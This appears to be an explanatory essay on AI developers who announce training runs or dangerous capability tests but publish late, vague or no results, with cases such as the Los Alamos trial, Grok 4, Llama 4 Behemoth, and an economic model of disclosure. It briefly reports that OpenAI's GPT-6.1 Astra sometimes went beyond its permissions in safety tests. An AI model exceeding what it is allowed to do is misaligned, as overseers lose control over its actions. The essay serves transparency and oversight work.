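# Announced but Unreported AI Training Runs and Evaluations: What Developers Should Disclose

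## Announcements, results and the steps between them

The companies that build the most capable AI models often tell the public that they have begun to train a new one, or that they will test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They may publish a result within weeks, or they may never publish one. An *announcement* is any public statement about a planned, current or finished training run or evaluation, whether or not it includes a result. An *outcome report* is a published account of what the run or evaluation produced. A short notice that the company has abandoned the run counts as an outcome report.

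A few government institutes test models by arrangement with the developers, but everyone else outside the companies depends on what the developers publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, says the public and governments have limited knowledge of how developers build, test and use their most advanced models, especially models that stay inside the company. It also accepts that some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

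### One model, from plan to system card

Imagine a company that decides in January to build a model called Heron. Before training starts, the engineers have settled how much data and how many chips to use, and small trial runs give them a rough idea of how well the finished model will predict text. They know much less about which particular skills it will have. Investors and chip suppliers will know something about the plan too, because building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The public may hear the chief executive remark that a much larger model is on the way.

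The first training run starts in March. A *training run* is a period of computation in which software adjusts a model's internal settings, called weights, to improve its output by some measure. Heron's first run is pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Engineers save copies of the model during the run, called "snapshots" or "checkpoints", and can test each one immediately. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. According to the model's 2026 system card, early signs during training already pointed to very strong general capabilities.

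In March, the public hears at most that training has begun. Developers have a commercial reason to stay silent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of a new pre-training run among the things a developer would not want its competitors to have. It recommends informing auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

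By May the company has moved on to post-training, which turns the base model into something people can use. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones, for instance by checking a mathematical answer or running code. Developers typically alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specifications. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from size alone. Outsiders can therefore infer less about the eventual model from an announcement that pre-training has begun than they once could. The word "run" has also become ambiguous, because it can refer to either pre-training or reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*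 (2026) mentions the restart of a large run on 28 August, which was a reinforcement learning run for future versions of a model that the company had not yet released.

Meanwhile, another team has been running *dangerous capability evaluations* on Heron's snapshots. These test whether a model could help cause severe harm. An evaluation may be a set of exam-like questions on virology, a trial that compares what novices achieve with and without the model, or a session in which experts try to get the model to plan an attack. The result depends heavily on *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will score badly, but the score will mean little if a user can later get around the refusals. Testers therefore often use a version without safeguards, give it software tools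 and let it try several times.

Companies differ in how far they commit to thorough elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a non-profit evaluation group, records a commitment on elicitation in seven of them. OpenAI's policy, which METR quotes, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. Practice can also fall short of policy. In an October 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but any score still depends partly on how hard the testers tried.

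The company compares the results with its *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which its own policy or a law requires stronger safeguards or a report. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. No single test measures this, so staff have to judge it from many partial results, which gets harder as models improve. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says that the model had reached the top of many of its most objective tests and that the company's conclusions rested increasingly on subjective assessment. By July, Heron's makers have scores for half a dozen snapshots and are debating in an internal memo what they mean, while the public may know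 only that tests are under way.

In August employees start to use Heron in their daily work. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the developing organisation, and argues that the world's most advanced systems will always exist there first. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model the company relies on for sensitive work, such as AI research or producing training data, even when customers can use the same model. Their definition suits someone worried about what AI does inside laboratories. Exclusively internal use matters more for missing results, because outsiders can at least examine a model that customers have.

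The company probably learns more about Heron from internal use than from any exam, because hundreds of people now give it real work and see where it fails. Outsiders get almost none of this information. A public release brings scrutiny, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment generates no comparable signals. Internal use can begin weeks before the developer publishes a system card. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The system card came out six weeks later, on 7 April, according to *Overview*, an online guide to the card.

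In October the company decides what to do with Heron. It can release the model to everyone, restrict it to selected customers, train it further or shelve it. If it releases Heron, it will normally publish a *system card*, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards (some companies call it a model card or model report). Most, but by no means all, of what the company has learned since March first becomes public in this card. The Mythos Preview card, for example, covers only the final snapshot, apart from stated exceptions. Developers also sometimes correct a card after publishing it. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has a change log in which Anthropic (2026) corrects, among other things, its account of how it had graded one of the published tests.

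Developers customarily publish a card when they release a model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes such reports as documentation of safety testing for *newly deployed* models, and Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a card without making the model generally available. If Heron's makers had shelved it in October, no custom would have prompted them to report what they found.

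### A ladder of statements

The table lists public statements the company could have made about Heron over these ten months, from least to most informative. All the examples are invented.

| Statement | Example | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Run planned | "Next year we will train our largest model yet." | An intention |
| Run begun | "Heron started training this week." | The company has committed money and chips |
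| Test planned | "We will test Heron for biological risk before release." | A promise that anyone can check later |
| Test done | "Outside experts have finished testing Heron for biological risk." | Somebody now holds a result |
| Threshold verdict | "Heron did not reach our biological risk threshold." | The side of the line on which the company places the model |
| Score | "Heron got 61% on our virology test." | A number, of use to those who know the test |
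| Score with method | "The release version, with refusals removed and web search on, averaged 61% over ten runs of 200 questions; virologists averaged 40%." | What the model did under known conditions |

Runs and tests go unreported when a company makes a statement from the top rows of this table but not one from the bottom rows. Companies readily make the top-row statements at events and in interviews, and readers can easily read too much into them. A *capability disclosure* is a statement specific enough for an outsider to learn what an identified model can do. No statement from the top row through "test done" qualifies. A threshold verdict might qualify if the company has defined the threshold precisely enough.

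The word "identified" in that definition also needs care, because Heron is a working name for a series of snapshots. The company may sell the last snapshot under another name, or sell two products from one run. A score for the June snapshot does not measure the model customers get in October. If the names change, an outsider may not be able to match an announcement to its result, even when the company has published both.

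The steps of the ladder are also less even than a table makes them look. Neither a verdict nor a bare score can replace the other, since only the verdict gives a conclusion and only the score gives evidence. Besides yes or no, a verdict can be that the developer cannot rule something out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that preliminary evaluations of its coming model Astra did not let it rule out the highest threshold in its policy for cyberattack ability, but it gave no scores. On 1 September OpenAI declared the threshold met and published some results, leaving further detail to the system card. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the model came out two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI published a safety overview with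 it.

One of the 1 September results was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI added that it was concerned about contamination, meaning that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it had built a second test from more recent flaws. Without that explanation, readers would not have known how far to trust the perfect score. Reporting standards address how much detail about method developers should give. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), the best-known checklist, covers such things as the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the number of runs.

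### Four kinds of missing result

Suppose the company promised in the spring to test Heron for biological risk before release. It is now December, Heron has been on sale for two months, and nobody outside the company can find a result. Four different things may have happened.

The company may have run no test. That would break this particular promise, but it would not breach every policy, because many require full testing only after a trigger is met. METR's comparison has examples from December 2025. The Emirati company G42 presumes a model is below a threshold if it does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have placed definitively below that threshold. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, made its full set of dangerous capability evaluations conditional on a score above 50% on a public programming test. Under rules like these, a company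 can truthfully say it follows its policy and still have no biological result to publish.

In other cases, the company ran the test but did not report the results. The scores exist in a memo or slide deck, and an outside tester or regulator may also have seen them. The company could publish them immediately, which it could not do if it had never run the test.

A report can be complete, and even excellent, but late. If Heron's full results appear in January, customers will already have been using it for three months. People who argue about whether a report is late often measure from different dates. A card published on release day is on time for customers but two months late for anyone concerned about Heron's use inside the company since August. Late reports are also different from late tests. When Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the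 interval its policy allowed, the delay was in the testing. A postponement to a stated event, such as OpenAI's promise of further detail at Astra's launch, is much easier to check than "in due course". Without a stated date or event, outsiders cannot tell in December whether Heron's result is late, withheld or non-existent.

The last possibility is that the company reported on time, but too vaguely for the report to be useful. Heron's card might describe its biological testing in one line, as having "raised no significant concerns". McCaslin and colleagues note that real reports often omit basic details of method, and that some rate a model above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were. Low scores are the hardest to interpret when a report is vague. A model may do badly on a dangerous test because it lacks the ability, because the testers did too little to draw it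 out, or because safeguards blocked its answers, and a reader given only the score can't tell which. Vague reports are also the hardest of these failures to count, because anyone who checks only whether the company published a system card will record Heron's result as reported.

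## Announced runs and tests whose results did not appear

Real cases are less clear-cut than Heron's. A result can be missing because the company dropped its plan, replaced the model, published late or withheld the result, and more than one of these can apply to the same project. Of the five cases below, a laboratory trial at Los Alamos and the safety tests of xAI's Grok 4 are mainly cases of late results. An unnamed OpenAI model and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth probably both gave way to other plans. OpenAI appears to have withheld its test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. Where a search in October 2026 found no result, one may still exist, perhaps in an appendix or under another model's name.

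### The Los Alamos laboratory trial

On 10 July OpenAI (2024) announced a joint evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. OpenAI's earlier work on biological threats had tested only written answers. Someone may know that a sample needs mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, but be unable to perform it. In the new study, experts and novices would carry out harmless laboratory tasks, such as putting foreign genetic material into a host organism, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They would have help from GPT-4o, which could take in images and speech, so they could show it the bench and ask what to do next. OpenAI wanted to measure the *uplift*, meaning how much better people did with the model than without it.

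The company set no date for the results. It wrote that it looked forward to them, which is not a promise to publish. Accounts of the plan also differed on whom the study would test. In its announcement the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) mentioned only tests of experts' abilities. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* described a first experiment in which AI would help someone who might lack skill in molecular biology engineer *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin. Anyone checking later whether the partners had done what they announced would have had to choose among three descriptions.

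OpenAI could have used the result within months. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It rated the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk "medium". Under its policy at the time, a "high" rating would have prevented an immediate release. To justify the lower rating, OpenAI argued that making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. The Los Alamos trial would have tested that claim directly. But as the blog post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* pointed out, OpenAI released the model before the trial had finished and shared no preliminary results. In the system card, OpenAI said only that the laboratory evaluations were in development.

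OpenAI relied on three multiple-choice tests instead. The first asks for corrections to faulty laboratory protocols. The final model scored 81% on it, while human experts with access to Google had scored about 79%. The second covered practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. A near-final version of the model scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison. The model fell clearly short only on the third test, which covered DNA cloning, scoring 39% against 60% for experts. The post claimed only that these scores could not rule out the possibility that o1-preview could guide a novice through laboratory work.

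On 2 July, a year after the announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory published a short news item, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). According to the item, AI had guided non-experts through engineering *E. coli* to produce insulin, and the findings showed ways AI can raise novices' skills for both beneficial and malicious purposes. The item did not name the model and gave no figures, so readers could tell that the test had been done and that the result pointed towards some uplift, but not how much.

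The figures came on 15 December 2025, seventeen months after the announcement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) described a pilot study with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, the full version of the model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. The other five could use the internet without AI. Everyone had three days to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli*, get the bacteria to make proinsulin (a precursor of insulin) and prepare a sample for mass spectrometry. Those who failed could try again.

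| Outcome | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The top row is weak evidence, though it looks impressive. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have finished first time in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. The groups differ by one person on the last row, the study's own test of success. Romero-Severson and colleagues said the study was too small for statistically significant results. They also found the task too easy to separate the groups well, but staff had helped participants who got stuck, which makes the control group's success harder to interpret.

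The published trial also differs from the one OpenAI had announced. The partners had replaced GPT-4o with o1, which participants used by text, and the trial had no expert group. The camera-and-voice version of ChatGPT appears only in an account of the preparatory work, where volunteers found it distracting and it kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Romero-Severson and colleagues did not report completion rates or the number of volunteers for these sessions. Part of the result was late, and the partners had either dropped the expert group or not reported on it. A search found no quantitative result for GPT-4o and no result of any kind for experts.

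Some of the delay is inherent in the method. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimated that designing such a trial, getting ethical approval and running it could take weeks to months, and concluded that nobody could do this for every new model. They suggested running a few large trials and using them to build quicker tests. That is a fair reason for a late result, but OpenAI could still have said in 2024 that it had changed the model and when it expected to report.

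The day after the date on the Los Alamos paper, OpenAI published *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), a study of GPT-5 carried out with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard cloning procedure, and scientists carried them out and returned the data. After several rounds, the same amount of starting DNA yielded 79 times as many correct clones. The study measured how well a model could improve a procedure when skilled people did the handling. It had no novices and did not compare people with and without AI, so it can't provide the missing result from the 2024 plan, although it is easy to mistake for it.

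A much closer substitute came from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which describes what it calls the largest and longest randomised trial of AI help for novices doing complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory. Participants both with and without AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The study also warns that models' strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate their effect on laboratory work. These findings give some support to OpenAI's 2024 argument about hands-on skill and are a good reason not to conclude much from five people using ChatGPT, but they do not show how GPT-4o performed in the sessions at Los Alamos.

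### Grok 4

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, and safety researchers at rival companies publicly criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI and director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, replied on social media that it was false to say the company had run no dangerous capability evaluations. Fortune reported that month that he gave no results. He also did not say when they might come out, so his reply belongs in the "test done" row of the ladder.

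xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch, with scores on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests. It is unclear whether these were the evaluations Hendrycks had in mind, or whether xAI had completed all of them before the launch. The timing matters because a company that tests a model before launch has a chance to act on what it finds, even if it publishes the results later.

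Any list of withheld results needs a date, because some results are published late. Grok 4 would have been on such a list on 1 August 2025, but would have moved to the late results a month later. The list also needs to record quality, since a published card can still leave a lot out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a comparison of companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, appeared four months after the Grok 4 card. It put xAI in a second tier with Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, well behind the top three companies, and found major gaps in how the second tier disclosed its risk assessments.

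### OpenAI's unnamed "next frontier model"

On 28 May OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", meaning a model among the most capable at the time. The company expected "the resulting systems" to bring it to a new level of capability on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI did not give the model's name or size, or say when training would finish.

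The sentence appeared in a post about a new safety committee of OpenAI's board. The committee would review the company's processes and safeguards for 90 days and report to the full board, and OpenAI would then tell the public which recommendations it had adopted. OpenAI did not promise to say how the training run turned out, but a reader could easily have taken the post as a commitment to report on the new model's safety, since it mentioned the model alongside the committee.

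The most likely candidate was GPT-4.5. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would next ship GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It came out on 27 February, nine months after the May post. Kahn (2025) reports that, according to two former employees, OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. The model never achieved the across-the-board improvement that name would have implied, so the company apparently chose a more modest one.

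If Orion was the model in the May post, OpenAI did report the run's outcome, in a technical paper published with GPT-4.5. OpenAI wrote in the paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, which was awkward given the original announcement, and deleted the line hours later without explanation. Altman warned that the model would not "crush benchmarks". Kahn reported that it beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on general knowledge, but that many early users found it weaker than OpenAI's smaller reasoning models at mathematics and coding. It also cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o.

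However, the link to Orion is inferred from timing, and a search found no statement from OpenAI confirming it. The May post used the plural "systems", and by the end of summer 2025 the company had also released o1, o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI may have used one base model in several products, or abandoned the May 2024 run and started another. The result may therefore have been public since early 2025, but outsiders can't be sure which announcement it belongs to. OpenAI could have removed most of this doubt by giving the run a code name in May and repeating it at release.

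### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta disclosed more about its unfinished model. On 5 April 2025 it released two models in its Llama 4 family and described a third, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. In the launch post, Meta said Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters and claimed it already beat GPT-4.5 and leading models from Anthropic and Google on several mathematics and science tests. The scores were for a snapshot taken during training, and nobody outside Meta had the model to check them.

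The post previewed Behemoth but gave no firm release date. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July the New York Times reported that leaders of Meta's new "superintelligence" laboratory had discussed abandoning it. Meta's next flagship was a different model. A search found no release of Behemoth, no final scores and no formal notice that Meta had ended the project.

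Meta still got some value from the run, because it had used Behemoth to help train one of the two smaller models. A company can therefore get what it wanted from a large run and have little reason to finish the model it advertised. The April scores may also have been accurate. A snapshot can do well on mathematics tests and still disappoint the people turning it into a product, especially if rivals release something better in the meantime.

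Without a final report, the April scores are still Meta's last published information about Behemoth's capabilities. Readers who find them today may think they describe a finished model. It is also unclear whether Meta ever tested Behemoth for dangerous capabilities. This would matter if the company kept the model for internal use, which it could have done without telling anyone.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

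On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do. OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October. Readers would have expected a system card with the release, at least by custom. A search found no specific promise to publish these tests and, by early October, no published account of them.

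That leaves a one-line finding without any numbers. A model could fail to stay reliably within scope by overstepping in one run out of ten or one in ten thousand. The consequences also depend on whether it read a file without permission or, say, attacked another organisation's computers. Outsiders can't tell which safeguards were active, or whether OpenAI thinks further training would fix the problem. A government institute may have seen more in confidence.

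After only a couple of weeks, it is too early to say that OpenAI will never publish. Meta had a commercial disappointment with Behemoth, if the press reports are right, whereas OpenAI had a safety finding serious enough to stop a launch. Other people who build or use AI agents could probably learn from that finding even if nobody outside OpenAI ever uses this model. OpenAI could report it without releasing the model, since companies sometimes publish other work from unreleased models, such as mathematical results.

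### A count of Chinese releases

These five cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often results go missing. The broadest count so far comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, which looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reported in October that the firm found results that it could match to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). Only nine releases (1.1%) had a result at or before launch. For 813, the firm found no safety disclosure.

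Of the 31 matched results, 22 became available only after launch, so even among the releases for which a developer published something specific, late publication was more than twice as common as publication on time. The 31 and 813 releases add up to 844, and the news reports do not explain the remaining 13. Perhaps the developers of those 13 had disclosed something about safety that was too general to count as a match.

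According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report on the study, the researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, attempts to get round safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements about safe training or completed evaluations. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models, but a reader can't connect that statement to a result for any particular release.

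The percentage is lower partly because the researchers did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company releases a large model and nine smaller versions together, with a thorough safety report on only the large one, the method records one match in ten releases. That accurately reflects what each document covers, and a smaller version can behave differently, particularly in what it refuses. But a company that sells one model under one name would score 100% for the same amount of work. Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety, because companies name and divide their models differently.

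Of the 857 releases, 116 were research models and 741 were meant for products. A low rate of safety reports matters much less for small research models than for models that can plan a cyberattack. The average rate across all releases is therefore a poor guide to the rate for the few models that could do serious harm.

The count overstates testing for severe risks. A test of whether a chatbot produces insults would count as a safety result, so the 31 matches are not 31 dangerous capability evaluations. The Indian Express also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This narrower finding is more informative than the 3.6% figure because it concerns the most capable models and does not depend on how many smaller versions a company releases. Developers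 may still have published results on one or two of the three subjects.

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes an example of fuller disclosure. Its entry for Anthropic names biological tests, including one that asks virology questions with images and one that checks whether a model can help someone evade DNA order screening. It also records that Anthropic described its elicitation and gave human scores for comparison, and it cites twelve pages of a system card. SemiAnalysis offered no comparable count for American companies, so the 3.6% cannot show that Chinese developers publish a smaller share than American ones. If the firm had counted every minor American version separately, the American percentage might also look low.

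SemiAnalysis had access only to published documents and did not claim that the companies had failed to test their models. Its list of 857 also covers only releases, so it would omit a Chinese model that, like Behemoth, was announced with scores and then shelved, and any model that stayed inside the company.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rate the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, found that the site had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only selected scores. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

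The harm comes from choosing the best of many noisy scores. Suppose the 27 variants were equally good and their measured ratings differed only by chance. If the errors followed a bell curve, the highest rating would be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true level. A company that published only that rating would mislead its readers, even though the measurement was real. A rival that tested only one version and published its score would have no such advantage. In practice, some variants are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real, but a reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much.

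The site's operators disputed parts of the study and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer. That is a reasonable use of the site, and a private trial need not mislead anyone if the company takes a new measurement of the version it releases. Several of the study's researchers also worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. But what happened with Llama 4 supports their concern. Meta advertised the rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked far lower when the site later added it.

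The researchers found the private variants partly by asking anonymous models on the site who had made them. The count of 27 could miss variants that appeared outside the period they watched or that gave a wrong answer about their origin. It also excludes any comparisons Meta ran on its own computers. Because Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, the figure doesn't apply to tests of biological or cyber risk. In those tests, a developer might instead be tempted to publish the lowest of several scores and call the model safe.

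### Tests that nobody announced

Each of these counts depends on a public trace. SemiAnalysis needed a release, and the Chatbot Arena researchers needed a model that would answer their questions. Many tests leave no such trace. The team that tested half a dozen snapshots of Heron never mentioned most of those tests, and no outsider had reason to ask about them.

This makes it impossible to work out from public documents what share of its tests a company reports. Suppose a company announces ten tests in a year and publishes the results of eight. An outsider would put its reporting rate at 80%. If the company also ran ninety tests that it never mentioned, the true rate would be 8%, but the public record would be the same. Judging companies by their apparent rate would also encourage them to announce fewer tests, because a company could raise that rate to 100% by announcing a test only once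 it had decided to publish the result.

Readers can sometimes tell that a test is missing by comparing a company's new report with its earlier work. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index criticised Anthropic because the company's latest round of risk assessment included no human uplift trial, which the index treated as a decline from earlier practice. If a company had never published an uplift trial, readers would have had no earlier trial to compare against and would probably not have noticed the omission.

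## What outsiders can infer from a missing result

Outsiders have to guess why a result is missing, and their guess depends largely on how likely the result is to exist. Economists analyzed this kind of inference in the 1980s for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. A developer with an unpublished test score is in a similar position, although some of the differences are important.

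### The case for assuming the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should expect a box with no label to be empty.

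The same thing happens with test scores. Suppose the company that built Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, has given it a safety score between 0 (alarming) and 1 (reassuring), and everyone knows that the score exists. If readers assumed that any unpublished score was average, at 0.5, every company with a higher score would publish. The remaining unpublished scores would all be below 0.5 and average 0.25, so companies with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 would want to publish too. The average unpublished score would then fall to 0.125, and the process would continue until only a company with a score of zero had nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

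Readers can reach this conclusion without any experience of the company. In Grossman's proof, the seller can always reveal a product's exact quality, so a seller who is vaguer must expect to gain from it. Vagueness can raise the price only if buyers confuse a bad product with a better one, but the seller of the better product would lose from that confusion and so would have revealed its exact quality. Grossman assumed a single seller who would never meet the buyers again, because such a seller has the most reason to mislead them, and found that even this seller would reveal everything.

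Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything that matters.

If these models described AI developers accurately, developers would voluntarily release almost every result, and disclosure rules would be unnecessary. SemiAnalysis would then probably have found more than 31 matched safety results among 857 Chinese releases. Either the developers ran very few tests or at least one of the models' assumptions is wrong.

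One doubtful assumption is that readers can check what a company publishes. Grossman limited this part of his argument to facts that buyers can verify at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check easily. A statement that biological testing of Heron "raised no significant concerns" is also too vague, and a careful reader should give it little more weight than silence. Even an exact score is harder to verify than a diamond's weight, since a reader would need access to the model, the questions and the elicitation methods.

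### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

Milgrom pointed out that his model makes another strong assumption, that the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something and can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested a version in which the buyer could not verify how many pieces of data the salesman had, but did not explore it.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the closely related question of why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure a manager has any information. Managers who have none also stay silent and can't prove they have none, so investors can't distinguish them from managers withholding bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure When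 the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model and showed that managers withhold less as investors become more confident that managers are informed.

A developer that has run no test resembles Dye's uninformed manager. The safety score is again equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and outsiders assign probability *q* to the developer having a result. If the developer cares only about the score outsiders expect, it will publish scores above a cut-off, *t*, and hide those below it. At *t*, it has no preference between publishing and hiding.

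An outsider who hears nothing has to weigh two possibilities. With probability 1 − *q*, the developer has no result, and the best guess at the score is the overall average, 1/2. With probability *qt*, it has a result below the cut-off. These hidden scores are spread evenly between 0 and *t*, so their average is *t*/2. The average score an outsider should expect after silence is therefore:

[(1 − *q*) × 1/2 + *qt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

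A developer whose score is exactly *t* does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal *t*. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

*qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0

The positive solution is:

*t* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) ÷ *q*

From the same figures, the chance that a silent developer is hiding a result comes to 1 − √(1 − *q*).

| Probability that a result exists (*q*) | The developer hides scores below (*t*) | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result |
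|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

The middle column also gives the score outsiders should expect when a developer reports nothing. At *q* = 0.5, silence lowers their estimate only from 0.5 to 0.41, and about seven in ten silent developers have no result to withhold. At *q* = 0.99, the estimate falls to 0.09, close to the empty-box case. Raising outsiders' certainty that a test took place from 90% to 99% lowers the cut-off almost as much as raising it from 50% to 90%, so removing the last doubts is worthwhile.

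These figures treat alarming and reassuring scores as equally likely, which is probably wrong for most models. Suppose instead that only one model in twenty is dangerous, that a test would always reveal this, and that developers publish every reassuring result and hide every alarming one. If a developer reports nothing, the chance that its model is dangerous rises from 5% to about 10% if *q* is 0.5, to 34% if *q* is 0.9 and to 84% if *q* is 0.99. At *q* = 0.5, an outsider who assumed that every silent developer had a dangerous model would be wrong nine times out of ten.

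### How an announcement changes the inference

When a developer announces it has finished a test, *q* rises to nearly 1, so outsiders can infer more from continued silence about the result. Dan Hendrycks did this for Grok 4 when he said xAI had run dangerous capability evaluations. Before then, an outsider could reasonably have thought the company had no results to publish.

An announcement that a test is only planned raises *q* by less, because companies drop or change their plans. The increase also grows with time. Suppose 80% of planned tests go ahead, half of these finish within six months and the rest within two years. Six months after the announcement, *q* is 0.4 and the cut-off is 0.44. After two years, *q* is 0.8 and the cut-off has fallen to 0.31. A developer with a score of 0.35 would do better to stay silent at six months but publish at two years. If companies delay results for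 this reason, late results will tend to be worse than prompt ones. However, many results are late because the work takes time, as it did at Los Alamos, so lateness alone is weak evidence that a company was hiding something.

The cut-off is also lower if outsiders can learn of a test without relying on the developer to mention it, which is one argument for registration. Otherwise, a developer can wait for its scores and mention only the tests that went well, so *q* stays low for the tests that went badly. An announcement is therefore more useful if the developer makes it before seeing the result.

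Even when outsiders know that a company has run tests, they may not know how many. In a second version of his model, Milgrom assumed that the buyer could take in only a limited number of findings. The salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each unreported finding is no better than the worst one reported. The buyer can reason this way only if he knows how many findings there are. If a company runs ten tests whose scores are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best three will average about 0.82, while all ten will average about 0.5. A reader who thinks the company ran only three tests will take 0.82 as representative of the model's performance.

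### Results that please investors and worry regulators

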